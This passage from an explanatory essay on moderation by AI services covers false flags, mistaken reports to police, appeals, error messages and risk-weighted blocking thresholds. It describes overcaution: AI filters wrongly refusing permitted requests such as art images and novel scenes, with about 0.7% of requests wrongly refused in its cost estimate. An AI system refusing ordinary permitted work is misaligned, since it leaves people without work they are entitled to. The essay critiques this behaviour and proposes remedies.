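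Most flags can be false, so reviewers may be reading requests from mostly innocent users. A service can delete these users' files promptly to prevent later leaks, but a reviewer will already have seen them.

A mistaken report to the authorities is much worse than a mistaken block. Suppose a father uploads a photograph of his baby's rash and asks whether he should see a doctor. If a classifier flags it as abuse and the provider reports him, he may face a police investigation over a medical question. If one in 200 of OpenAI's reports in the first half of 2025 had been mistaken, there would have been about 375 mistaken reports. There seems to be no public figure for the real error rate, and one would be well worth publishing. Human review should prevent many such mistakes, but it requires a reviewer to look at private photographs like the father's.

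### Softer measures

A service could replace some blocks with warnings, as the University of Chicago recommends in its summary of the study by Gao and colleagues. A warning suits a violent scene in a novel, where the main risk is that an adult sees something unpleasant after choosing to continue, but it doesn't protect the person depicted in a fake nude, who isn't the one who would see it. If warnings count towards a ban, a novelist who knows that three false alarms may close her account will avoid difficult scenes even if the service never blocks one.

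Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but only five of the 14 services clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and those appeals were mostly for account restrictions. One user reported waiting five months to get an OpenAI account back. In *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose request for an art image was blocked describes finding no way to appeal, even though the error message included an invitation to contact OpenAI.

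Reviewing appeals need not be very expensive. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and wrongly refuses 0.7% of them, it makes 70,000 mistakes a day. If users appeal 2% of these and each appeal takes three minutes to review, the service needs about nine full-time reviewers, plus more for appeals against correct decisions. The other 98% of mistakes remain uncorrected, so finding their causes and retraining the filter helps more. Reviewers should handle appeals against account bans first, because a banned user can't try another prompt.

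Providers can also offer appeals without storing everyone's requests. A user who wants a review can resubmit the blocked prompt or image and agree to let someone see it, although a service that keeps few or no logs would have more trouble checking whether the appeal matched the original request.

Clearer rules would help too, but publishing every banned word would also help people get around the filter. A service can instead name the rule and the stage at which it blocked the request. OpenAI already does some of this for developers. The error message quoted in *API Issue*, another forum post, lists the category as sexual and the stage as output. The developer can at least tell that the finished image was the problem and doesn't have to keep guessing at forbidden words.

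The most useful change would be to set separate thresholds for grave and minor harms. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that an item is prohibited, and the service considers missing a prohibited item k times as bad as blocking a permitted one. It should block the item when k × p is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (k + 1).

If blocking an allowed item is as bad as missing a prohibited one, as it might be for gore in a horror story, the service should block only items that are more likely than not to break the rule. If missing a prohibited item is 999 times as bad, as it might be for CSAM, the service should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule. A single threshold for both would be far too strict for the horror story or far too loose for CSAM.

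Sora 2 partly works this way, with tighter limits when an uploaded picture may show a minor and for videos in its public feed. A classifier's score is often a poor estimate of the true probability, so a service has to check the scores against reviewed examples before using this formula. Engineers also can't measure k. A novelist and a student whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her would choose very different values, and a company that consults only its paying users will mostly hear views like the novelist's.
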